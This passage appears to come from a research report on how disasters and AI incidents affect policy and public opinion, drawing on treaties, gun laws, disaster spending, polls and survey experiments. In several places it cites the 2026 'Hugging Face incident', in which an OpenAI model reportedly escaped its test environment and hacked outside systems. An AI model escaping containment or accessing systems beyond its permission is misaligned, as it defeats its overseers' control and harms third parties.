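Looking only at treaties also misses some of the largest effects. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany decided to close all of its reactors, according to AI Impacts. Italy had already closed its plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl.

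### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 two chemists, Molina and Rowland, proposed that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry successfully resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to phase the chemicals out. By then the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a major producer, had come to support regulation because it expected to profit from substitutes. Ronald Reagan's administration, which usually opposed regulation, pushed for a strong treaty.

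Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, about two months before the scientists published their finding. AI Impacts lists this second treaty among the results of the discovery, so even a careful list of consequences can include an earlier step.

COVID-19 was the deadliest of the five events and has been the slowest to produce a treaty. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, and its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The agreement can't open for signature until members also settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

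| Event | Main international response | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Safety reviews of plants, on request | About 3 years | No |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | Just over 2 years | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Action plan | 6 months | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | Not yet in force |

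### Five conditions for an international agreement

AI governance researchers who compared these cases concluded that a disaster is most likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions hold:

- a trusted institution with technical expertise already exists and can bring governments together;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- political incentives favour cooperation;
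- a workable solution is ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad. COVID-19 reached every part of the world, and an institution already existed to deal with it, but governments argued about where the virus came from, and rich countries secured vaccines for their own people first. The conditions explain Fukushima less well. The IAEA existed, the cause was clear and Switzerland had a text ready, so the explanation has to be weak political support and harm that fell mostly within Japan.

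Five cases can't show which of five conditions matter. Each condition can be present or absent, so there are 32 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most five. The researchers also knew the outcomes when they identified the conditions. This hindsight matters most for the condition on political incentives. A forecaster looking at the ozone layer in early 1985 would have seen a president hostile to regulation and an industry that had fought controls for ten years, and would probably have marked that condition as unmet.

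The researchers call their five conditions a rough map, not a predictive model. Applied to AI, the conditions suggest that a disaster tomorrow would not quickly lead to a treaty. No international body on AI combines technical expertise with the trust of rival powers, as the IAEA did. The cause might also be much harder to establish than the source of radioactive fallout. But a forecaster who knew only that binding treaties are rare would make the same prediction, so a correct prediction would be little evidence for the conditions.

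### Chatham House on crises and AI governance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. It uses desk research and expert interviews to compare COVID-19 with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. The researchers chose these three partly because governments responded to them so differently.

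During the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks, and stricter national laws and international capital rules followed. Chatham House attributes the speed of the response partly to existing institutions, damage that hit all the major economies at once, and a shared understanding of how trouble spreads between banks. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though many suffered from the crisis.

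WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments. An independent researcher stopped its spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Afterwards, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

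Chatham House concludes from these cases that four factors affect whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how people frame the event, whether somebody has the legitimate authority to act quickly, whether channels already exist for turning decisions into action, and whether the main players' incentives line up. The crises most likely to bring lasting change do undeniable harm, affect all major powers equally, and fall in a field with respected experts and existing ways to coordinate. An AI failure that froze banks in the United States, China and Europe on the same day would fit this description well, but a pandemic of disputed origin would not.

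The paper concludes from the financial crisis that economic damage shared by all the major powers offers the best prospects for comprehensive governance, and from WannaCry that a narrow, technical crisis may allow faster coordination than broad disruption. Both could be true, since the first is about how comprehensive the rules are and the second is about how fast coordination happens. But a forecaster who doesn't specify beforehand which outcome they are predicting could count almost any response as a correct prediction.

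The paper recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. Chatham House cites an American-led proposal to phase down HFCs, another group of industrial chemicals. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the change in 2016. Chatham House thinks crises often produce some kind of governance, but does not think they reliably produce good governance.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

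The United States has had enough mass shootings, in enough states, for researchers to measure their average effect on policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. It counts shootings in which at least four people died, excluding gang violence and most killings within families.

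The study used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that legislators introduce 16 gun bills in a state one year and 20 in the year after a shooting, while the average elsewhere rises from 16 to 17. Subtracting the rise of one elsewhere from the state's rise of four gives an estimated effect of three bills. The method assumes that, without the shooting, the state's count would have changed by the same amount as the average elsewhere. That is fairly plausible because mass shootings are so erratic. Of 32 economic, demographic and political variables, only unemployment was significantly related to where and when they happened.

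On average, a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in a typical state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by 2.3%. The effect on laws passed depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
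| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws that loosen gun control | 115% more | No significant change |
| Laws that tighten gun control | No significant change | No significant change |

Mass shootings have pushed gun laws in both directions, but the statistical evidence is much stronger for loosening than for tightening. After a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state allowed teachers to carry guns in schools, and one Republican legislator argued that this would let "the good guys" stop "the bad". After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, Connecticut passed what people then regarded as the country's toughest gun-control law.

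Luca and colleagues hired people to read summaries of the laws without knowing the state, the year or the purpose of the study. Two people read each summary and disagreed about 48% of them, so the results on loosening and tightening use only 37% of the laws. Shootings with ten or more deaths led to more tightening under both parties, but that finding comes from only 11 combinations of state and year. The method also misses any response that happened in every state at once, which could matter most for the most notorious shootings.

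Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, looked at individual legislators instead. They used votes on gun bills to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive, and checked whether the 90 whose districts had a mass shooting changed position afterward. The estimated average change was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but small shifts.

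The two studies are consistent if a shooting mainly prompts legislators to act on views they already hold. Party pressure may help keep those views from changing. A Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that, after a local shooting, the party said each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the story.

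For AI, this suggests forecasting the direction of a response separately from its size, and starting with what the people in power wanted before the incident. A legislature that favours AI might respond to a cyberattack by funding AI for defence and limiting companies' liability. Someone counting AI laws passed after the incident would record that as a success for safety. The comparison with guns is weaker where parties have not settled their positions on AI, because legislators there can change their minds more easily.

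### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

Politicians may also have little to gain from preventing the next disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending in over 3,000 American counties. It compared each county with itself over time, and removed nationwide swings, to estimate how spending affected votes for the president's party.

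Relief spending after disasters won votes for the president's party. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on votes. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

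Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimated that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Including later savings brought the total to about $15, assuming that flood defences wear out by 6% a year and that the money could have earned 4% annual interest elsewhere.

Voters may fail to reward spending on preparedness because they reward money they receive themselves. Some of the evidence fits this explanation better than the more obvious one, that voters are short-sighted. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and finished within a single presidential term. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and shared services such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes.

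The disasters did not lead to much preparation, either. Where damage was greater, relief spending rose, but preparedness spending showed no significant change. *Preparation versus relief* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2021) describes later research at the university. That research found that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they have never experienced a disaster, so living through one may not be enough to change their minds.

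If the pattern holds for AI, a president would gain more from compensating customers after an AI agent shut down their bank than from funding an agency to test such agents. But taxpayers pay for flood defences, while AI companies would bear much of the cost of safety rules, and voters might like those rules as a way to punish whoever caused the harm. A study of hurricanes and floods can't test this, because no company causes those disasters.

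### Natural hazards in 85 countries

The broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). Under a UN programme, governments graded their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). Nohrstedt and colleagues checked whether countries that had more, or worse, disasters than usual in 2007–2011 improved their grades more by 2011–2015.

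The relationship between a country's exposure to disasters and changes in its policy was very weak and slightly negative, whether exposure was measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events. For example, disaster deaths were nearly three times the long-term norm in Australia and less than half the norm in Canada, yet policy barely changed in either country.

Sixty-three of the 85 countries, or 74%, reported better policy in the later period. Anyone who picked one of these countries at random and looked at what followed its latest flood would find an improvement about three times out of four, even if floods had no effect on policy. Because governments everywhere are writing AI rules, someone writing a case study of an AI incident could easily credit the incident with rules that would have been written anyway.

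The study has limits. Governments may rate their own work too generously, and averages over four years could hide the effect of a single enormous disaster. Floods and storms are also too familiar to have much signal value, so the first AI disaster of a new kind might have more effect than another flood.

### The reference class problem

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to decide which of these events to count. To estimate how likely an AI disaster is to lead to a binding international agreement within three years, for example, the forecaster could use the five cases in the first table. Two of these, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, led to such an agreement within three years.

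Another is AI Impacts' list, which has 11 entries, excluding extreme weather because it is not a single event. They are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, the ozone hole, the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, mad cow disease, the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and three American medical studies that harmed or endangered people without their informed consent. Based on the results it gives, the same two events led to a binding international agreement within three years.

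| Reference class | Binding international agreement within three years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five compared cases | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| AI Impacts' single events | 2 of 11 | 18% |

The rate falls by more than half, although nothing in the world has changed. Both figures are also imprecise. Even if the five cases were a random sample, two out of five would fit a true rate between about 5% and 85%.

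Changing which outcomes count matters even more. If any national or international binding law, ban or closure counts, at least 8 of the 11 events on AI Impacts' list (73%) qualify. But those eight are not independent. Two of the medical studies led to the same American law, and the list attributes the same European bans on genetically modified crops to both mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved a genetically modified crop, so a forecaster looking only for rules on animal feed or cloning would have missed these bans.

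Like the AI incident databases, both classes probably overstate how often events lead to a response. AI Impacts set out to list events whose policy effects lasted for decades. A better class would include events regardless of what followed them, such as every industrial accident since 1970 that killed at least ten people. Many of those accidents would be unknown outside their region, and the share that led to a treaty would almost certainly be far below 18%.

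## Polls and experiments on public attitudes

Researchers can use disasters in other industries to estimate how often incidents lead to new laws, but they can study public opinion on AI more directly by asking people. They can repeat a poll question before and after an incident, look for beliefs that correlate with support for regulation, compare answers given before and after an event that happened during a survey, or show people a message and measure how their answers change. These methods differ in how well they separate the effect of an incident from everything else that affects opinion.

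### American opinion in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted more control over it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A week later, a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that works with the Associated Press, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

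In February, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). If this figure and Quinnipiac's 86% are both accurate, at least half of adults support safety standards but doubt the government that would probably enforce them.

The University of Maryland showed people arguments for and against regulation, then asked whether AI programs should have to pass a government test before use. In 2024, 81% were in favour, and in a later survey 79% were. An incident can hardly raise support this high, and a 25-point rise would be impossible. Support for stronger positions, such as the 30% support for stopping development, has more room to change, and so does how much people care about the issue.

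### Before and after an incident

Researchers can estimate an incident's effect on opinion by comparing answers to the same question from before and after it. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had asked twice before the incident whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and asked again in September.

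| Date of poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm fell by two points over the period that included the incident, a change the pollsters describe as little. The big rise had come earlier, and it mostly reflected a seven-point fall in the share with no opinion, since the share expecting more good fell by only four points.

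The incident may still have had an effect. Concern might have fallen further without it, and many other things could have influenced the answers over six months. The question is also a poor match for the event, because someone could be alarmed by a model that breaks out of its test environment and still expect AI to be useful at work. A question about whether companies can control their models would have been a better test, but pollsters would have had to ask it before the incident as well as after.

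In a longer series of polls, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the answers from *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) with the share of people who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI.

| Date of poll | More concerned than excited | Had heard a lot about AI |
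|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 26% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 48% (February, new wording) |

Nearly all of the change happened in the first eight months, when concern rose by 14 points. No AI disaster occurred in that time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before the December survey and released a more capable model the following March. Well-known researchers then called for a pause in development and warned of human extinction. The poll can't separate the effects of the products from those of the warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had raised public interest in regulating AI, so the products are a somewhat more likely explanation.

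After August 2023, people kept hearing more about AI, but overall concern stopped rising. A model that predicted concern from how much people hear about AI would have worked in early 2023 but failed for the next three years.

The flat total also combines two large, opposite shifts that nearly cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. An incident could likewise frighten one group and reassure another, perhaps because the second group saw somebody deal with it, and leave the national figure unchanged.

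Some pollsters ask people directly whether an event changed things, which avoids the need for an earlier poll. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, then polled voters. In its *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations*, 59% thought the chaos increased the need for regulation and 13% thought it reduced the need. But people who already wanted regulation would naturally choose "increases", so the 59% may include very few who changed their minds.

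### Why different questions don't make a trend

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long. Our World in Data (2026) describes two twice-yearly YouGov surveys as among the few sources that show trends over time. Analysts may therefore resort to joining polls from different organisations to fill the gaps.

Comparing one pollster's figure with another's can give a badly wrong trend. Gallup (2026) also asks whether AI does more harm than good, but it lets people answer that the two are equal, which Quinnipiac does not. The share choosing more harm in Gallup's surveys was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, it was 44% in 2025 and 55% in March 2026. Going from Gallup's 2025 figure to Quinnipiac's 2026 figure would show a rise of 24 points, while going from Quinnipiac's 2025 figure to Gallup's 2026 figure would show a fall of five. Within each series, the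 share rose between 2025 and 2026, by 8 points for Gallup and 11 for Quinnipiac. Forecasters should therefore compare changes across pollsters, since these roughly agree even though the levels are far apart.

Results vary even more for questions about extinction. YouGov asked about technology in general. In a poll for the American magazine The Argument, 3,008 registered voters were asked how likely extinction was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

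| Pollster | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

"Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". Some of YouGov's respondents may also have had nuclear weapons in mind. "Concerned" is ambiguous too. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance might be very concerned because extinction would be terrible, or not concerned because it is unlikely.

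If a disaster happened tomorrow and a pollster then found 73% concerned about extinction, newspapers could compare this with the 41% or the 27% and report a large increase, even though Quinnipiac had already found 73% before the disaster.

### Support that doesn't affect votes

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two, and they made up roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

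The political polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. AI was still not the top issue by the November elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, about three in ten chose the state of democracy, and the remaining three in ten or so chose other issues.

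People can tell a pollster they support regulation without giving anything up, but choosing a candidate because of AI usually means giving up something else they want. Agreement between the parties can further weaken the link between poll answers and votes. The University of Maryland found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted government tests for AI programs. If both candidates in a race promise these tests, voters can't use the issue to choose between them, and neither candidate loses much by failing to act later.

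Data centres are a partial exception. Large majorities of voters in 2026 opposed building them in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The buildings are visible and local, but a politician could satisfy these voters with planning rules that do not affect the safety of AI systems.

Jain expects public opinion on AI to move quickly if the danger becomes real, and compares it with opinion on abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until after the ruling was overturned. The comparison is imperfect because voters who were angry about the reversal knew which party to blame, while voters may not know this after an AI incident.

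Even an angry public might ask for something other than safety rules. According to Jain, if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear, voters would support measures such as a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income. These measures would help people after the harm, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters also reward spending on help after disasters.

### Which beliefs go with support for restrictions

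Surveys can also show which people want to slow AI down. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used 1,099 American adults' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023. The organisers recruited people to match the census on characteristics such as age, race and income.

Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI development and for bans, averaging three answers on a scale from 1 to 7 for each. The questions on slowing development covered public campaigns and regulation. The questions on bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. On average, people slightly favoured both slowing development (4.79) and bans (4.71).

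They then tried to predict these scores from four other measures:

- perceived risk, the average of four answers on whether AI is likely to cause extinction and may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations;
- trust in government, which combines one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI;
- trust in AI companies, including whether they put safety over profits;
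- trust in AI technologies, such as chatbots and robots.

The model is a pair of linear equations, which Bullock and colleagues estimated together because people who want to slow AI also tend to want bans. For slowing, the equation is:

Support = 0.49 × risk + 0.16 × government trust − 0.14 × company trust − 0.18 × AI trust + other factors

Each of these variables is measured in standard deviations from its average, so their coefficients can be compared. The other factors include age, gender, income, politics and how often people encounter AI.

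| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. With everything else in the model equal, the model predicts that someone one standard deviation (1.62 points) higher on perceived risk will be about 0.76 points higher on the slowing scale and 0.96 points higher on the ban scale. The background factors alone accounted for only 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

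The result for trust in government is less robust. On the single question about trust, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI (correlation −0.28). For the combined measure used in the model, the correlation is close to zero. The model's coefficient is positive only after controlling for trust in AI companies and in AI itself, because people who trust governments tend to trust those as well.

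*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no significant association between trust in government and support for regulation across seven countries, but people who perceived more risk were again more supportive. Respondents judged whether AI "requires regulation", a milder proposal than slowing it down or banning it, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, a forecaster should rely more on the risk result than on the trust result.

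### Why the risk coefficient can't predict an incident's effect

The 0.49 coefficient comes from comparing different people at one time, so it may not predict how the same people's views change after an incident. If an incident raised everyone's perceived risk by half a standard deviation, support for slowing AI would not necessarily rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as the coefficient implies.

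The difference between people may have other causes. Someone who dislikes big technology companies might both see more risk in AI and want to restrict it, and an accident would not make everyone else dislike those companies. People might also decide first that they want to stop AI, and then agree with any statement that it is dangerous. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores for both risk and regulation. Bullock and colleagues checked for such a pattern and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variation, below the usual threshold of 50%, but they acknowledge that the check isn't definitive.

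An incident would affect trust as well as perceived risk. Suppose regulators had approved the bank's AI agent a month before it froze card payments. Trust in the agent and its developer would fall, which in the model is associated with more support for slowing AI. But trust in government would probably fall too, and that is associated with less support for slowing AI.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans suggests that support for regulation doesn't depend on perceived risk as simply as the regression implies. Fearful messages about catastrophic AI risk raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful ones increased support for regulation more, partly because they made people think regulation would work. The exception was support for a six-month pause in AI development, where fear had the clearest effect. News of a disaster is likely to frighten people without giving them much hope, so it might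 increase support for a pause more than support for a new regulator.

### Surveys that an event interrupts

Sometimes an event happens while pollsters are still collecting answers. Suppose a survey runs from Monday to Sunday, and card payments freeze on Thursday morning. The people who answered before the freeze become an unplanned comparison group for those who answered after it. Because everyone answered the same questions in the same week, slow trends such as the growing use of chatbots should barely affect the comparison.

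*Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) sets out the conditions for this design. Its example is the January 2015 attack on Charlie Hebdo, a French satirical magazine, which happened while interviewers were working on the European Social Survey. The comparison is valid only if people who answered after the event don't differ from those who answered before it in ways that affect their opinions, and if nothing else connected with the date changed the answers.

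Both conditions can easily fail. People who answer an online survey on its first day may be online more than later respondents, which could affect how they feel about AI. A government announcement the day after the incident might be the real cause of a shift in opinion. Researchers can check whether people surveyed before and after the incident match on age, education and party. They can also test a false date for the incident and see if an effect still appears, or look at a question the incident should not affect, such as support for a new motorway.

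The design also needs large samples. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. If an incident had divided the sample into two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between them would have been about 3.6 points. With 1,000 respondents, it would have been at least six points.

Open data from the AIMS survey could be used to test whether alarm among experts reaches the public within weeks. On 30 May 2023, while the survey was running, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, so answers from before and after that date could be compared, provided enough people had responded by then. However, the statement was a warning and not an incident, and the later respondents could be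 quite different from the earlier ones, because surveys that recruit to match the census often fill the easy groups first.

Many AI incidents have no clear date, however. The full extent of the Hugging Face incident took weeks to come out. Researchers can't divide survey responses into before and after a slow disclosure as neatly as they can for a bomb attack. The method therefore suits robotaxi crashes and outages better than incidents in which a company loses control of a model and investigates privately.

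When an event has a clear date, this design has a big advantage over an experiment because people hear about the event as they normally would, if at all. It therefore measures the effect on the whole public, including people who ignored the news. But it covers only the days until the survey closes. The Argument's poll took six days, so an incident in the middle would have left about three days of reactions. A small daily poll would depend less on when an incident happened and could follow the reaction for months.

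### Experiments with messages about AI

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants at random to read different texts. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their answers is due to the text, apart from sampling error. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys.

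Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested good and bad news about AI on 2,142 Americans. Some read about AI's energy use and emissions, others read that AI saves energy, and a control group read neither. The control group is needed to tell whether the bad news had any effect, because the good news alone could explain a gap between the other two groups. The texts named either a scientist or a journalist as the source, which made almost no difference. Participants answered questions about the environment and regulation on scales from −100 to 100.

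| Outcome | Effect of bad news | Effect of good news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |

The bad news changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Some readers may have already wanted stricter rules, since the control group's average was 41.7, well on the supportive side. The evidence for the small effect on support is not very strong. Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test, which also allows for bad news reducing support, would give about 0.054, just above the usual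 0.05 threshold.

The effect may also depend on who is reading. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), in which describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

People may react differently to a sudden failure than to a chronic problem like energy use. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, came closer to testing a real incident. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. In late July the firm cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to try to persuade focus groups of conservatives and liberals that AI could be catastrophic. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August the firm used the story of the Hugging Face incident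 instead, and conservatives and liberals both found the danger much more plausible.

The result fits the idea that an actual event can persuade people who aren't persuaded by expert warnings. But participants were not randomly assigned to scripts, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The July groups also supported all six policies presented to them whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have changed people's reasons for supporting the policies more than it changed their support.

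### Whether one AI's failure damages trust in others

An AI incident mainly threatens the developer of the system that failed, unless people blame AI in general. Then the whole industry stands to lose, and a general law becomes a more natural response. Kasperson and colleagues describe how contaminated Swiss cheese hurt sales of similar cheese from other producers, which suggests that blame can spread.

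Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this for AI in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). In their experiments, people read about a mistake made by an algorithm or an official in a public service, such as allocating disability benefits, and then judged how likely a similar mistake was elsewhere. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one official to another. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much alike and human beings as individuals.

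Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found a less consistent difference between reactions to AI and to humans in *The AI Double Standard* (2025). In their first experiment, with 720 people, immoral behaviour by one assistant made people think worse of all assistants of that kind, about equally for chatbots and humans. In another, with 684 people, the assistant had a name. People still thought worse of AI in general after a named chatbot behaved immorally, but they no longer thought worse of other humans after a named human did.

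Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern. Reading about AI that makes buildings more efficient made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, though the two products have little in common. The researchers conclude that people may put very different AI technologies into a single category.

After a serious incident, then, a rival company probably can't protect itself just by pointing out that it built a different model. But these experiments measured trust, moral judgement and buying intentions, and the effect on support for a law could be much smaller, as it was with the news about energy. People may also generalise less as they get to know AI better. Someone who uses three chatbots every week may treat them as separate products, just as drivers rarely conclude from one recall that all cars are unsafe.

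### From an experiment to the public

An experiment usually measures opinion minutes after people read a text, but a legislature may take a year to vote on a bill, and people hear other messages in the meantime. Chong and Druckman studied this for political issues other than AI in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). Opposing messages roughly cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A company that can wait for the first outrage to pass before announcing a repair may therefore have the stronger position.

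Competing arguments don't always reduce support for regulation. In a University of Maryland survey, 79% of people supported government tests after hearing the arguments for and against regulation. They also found the arguments in favour more convincing, including the argument that preventing harm is better than reacting to it. But the survey gave both sides equal space, and an industry with a large advertising budget would give its own side more.

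People also learn about AI by using it. In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center. For people who get useful answers every day, each answer may slightly offset the effect of a recent AI disaster on their attitudes.

Attention is probably the largest difference between an experiment and real life. Everyone in a treatment group gets the message, but most participants in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident until the researchers told them about it. A rough correction is to multiply the experimental effect by the share of people who notice an incident and by the share of the effect that lasts. If the effect is 5 percentage points, 30% of people notice and half of the effect remains after a month, opinion will have moved by 5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 percentage points, which an ordinary poll could not detect.

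The correction could also be too severe. Participants in the experiments read a short text once, while a real disaster might fill the news for weeks with pictures of victims, and people would talk about it with friends. A forecaster can adjust the estimate soon after an incident by asking a random sample of people what they have heard about it. If only one person in ten can describe what happened, a large change in national opinion is unlikely, however much the incident alarms those who know about it.

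## Surveys and field experiments with policymakers

Polls of the public can't show what legislators will do, because legislators also respond to party leaders, donors and rivals, who may want the opposite of what the public wants. In 2026, large majorities of Americans supported AI safety standards while super PACs (campaign groups that can raise unlimited money) were spending record sums against state candidates who backed tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). A legislator who sees both the polls and the attack ads might decide that voting for a safety rule is riskier than voting against it.

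Legislators are also hard to survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, to which 129 offices, or about 2%, replied. The sample resembled the full group in sex, chamber and years in office, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Offices that answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those that don't, and researchers can't correct for that by matching on party or sex. Members of Congress are fewer and busier, so researchers often question their aides or more junior politicians instead.

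### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, but support for specific policies did not change significantly.

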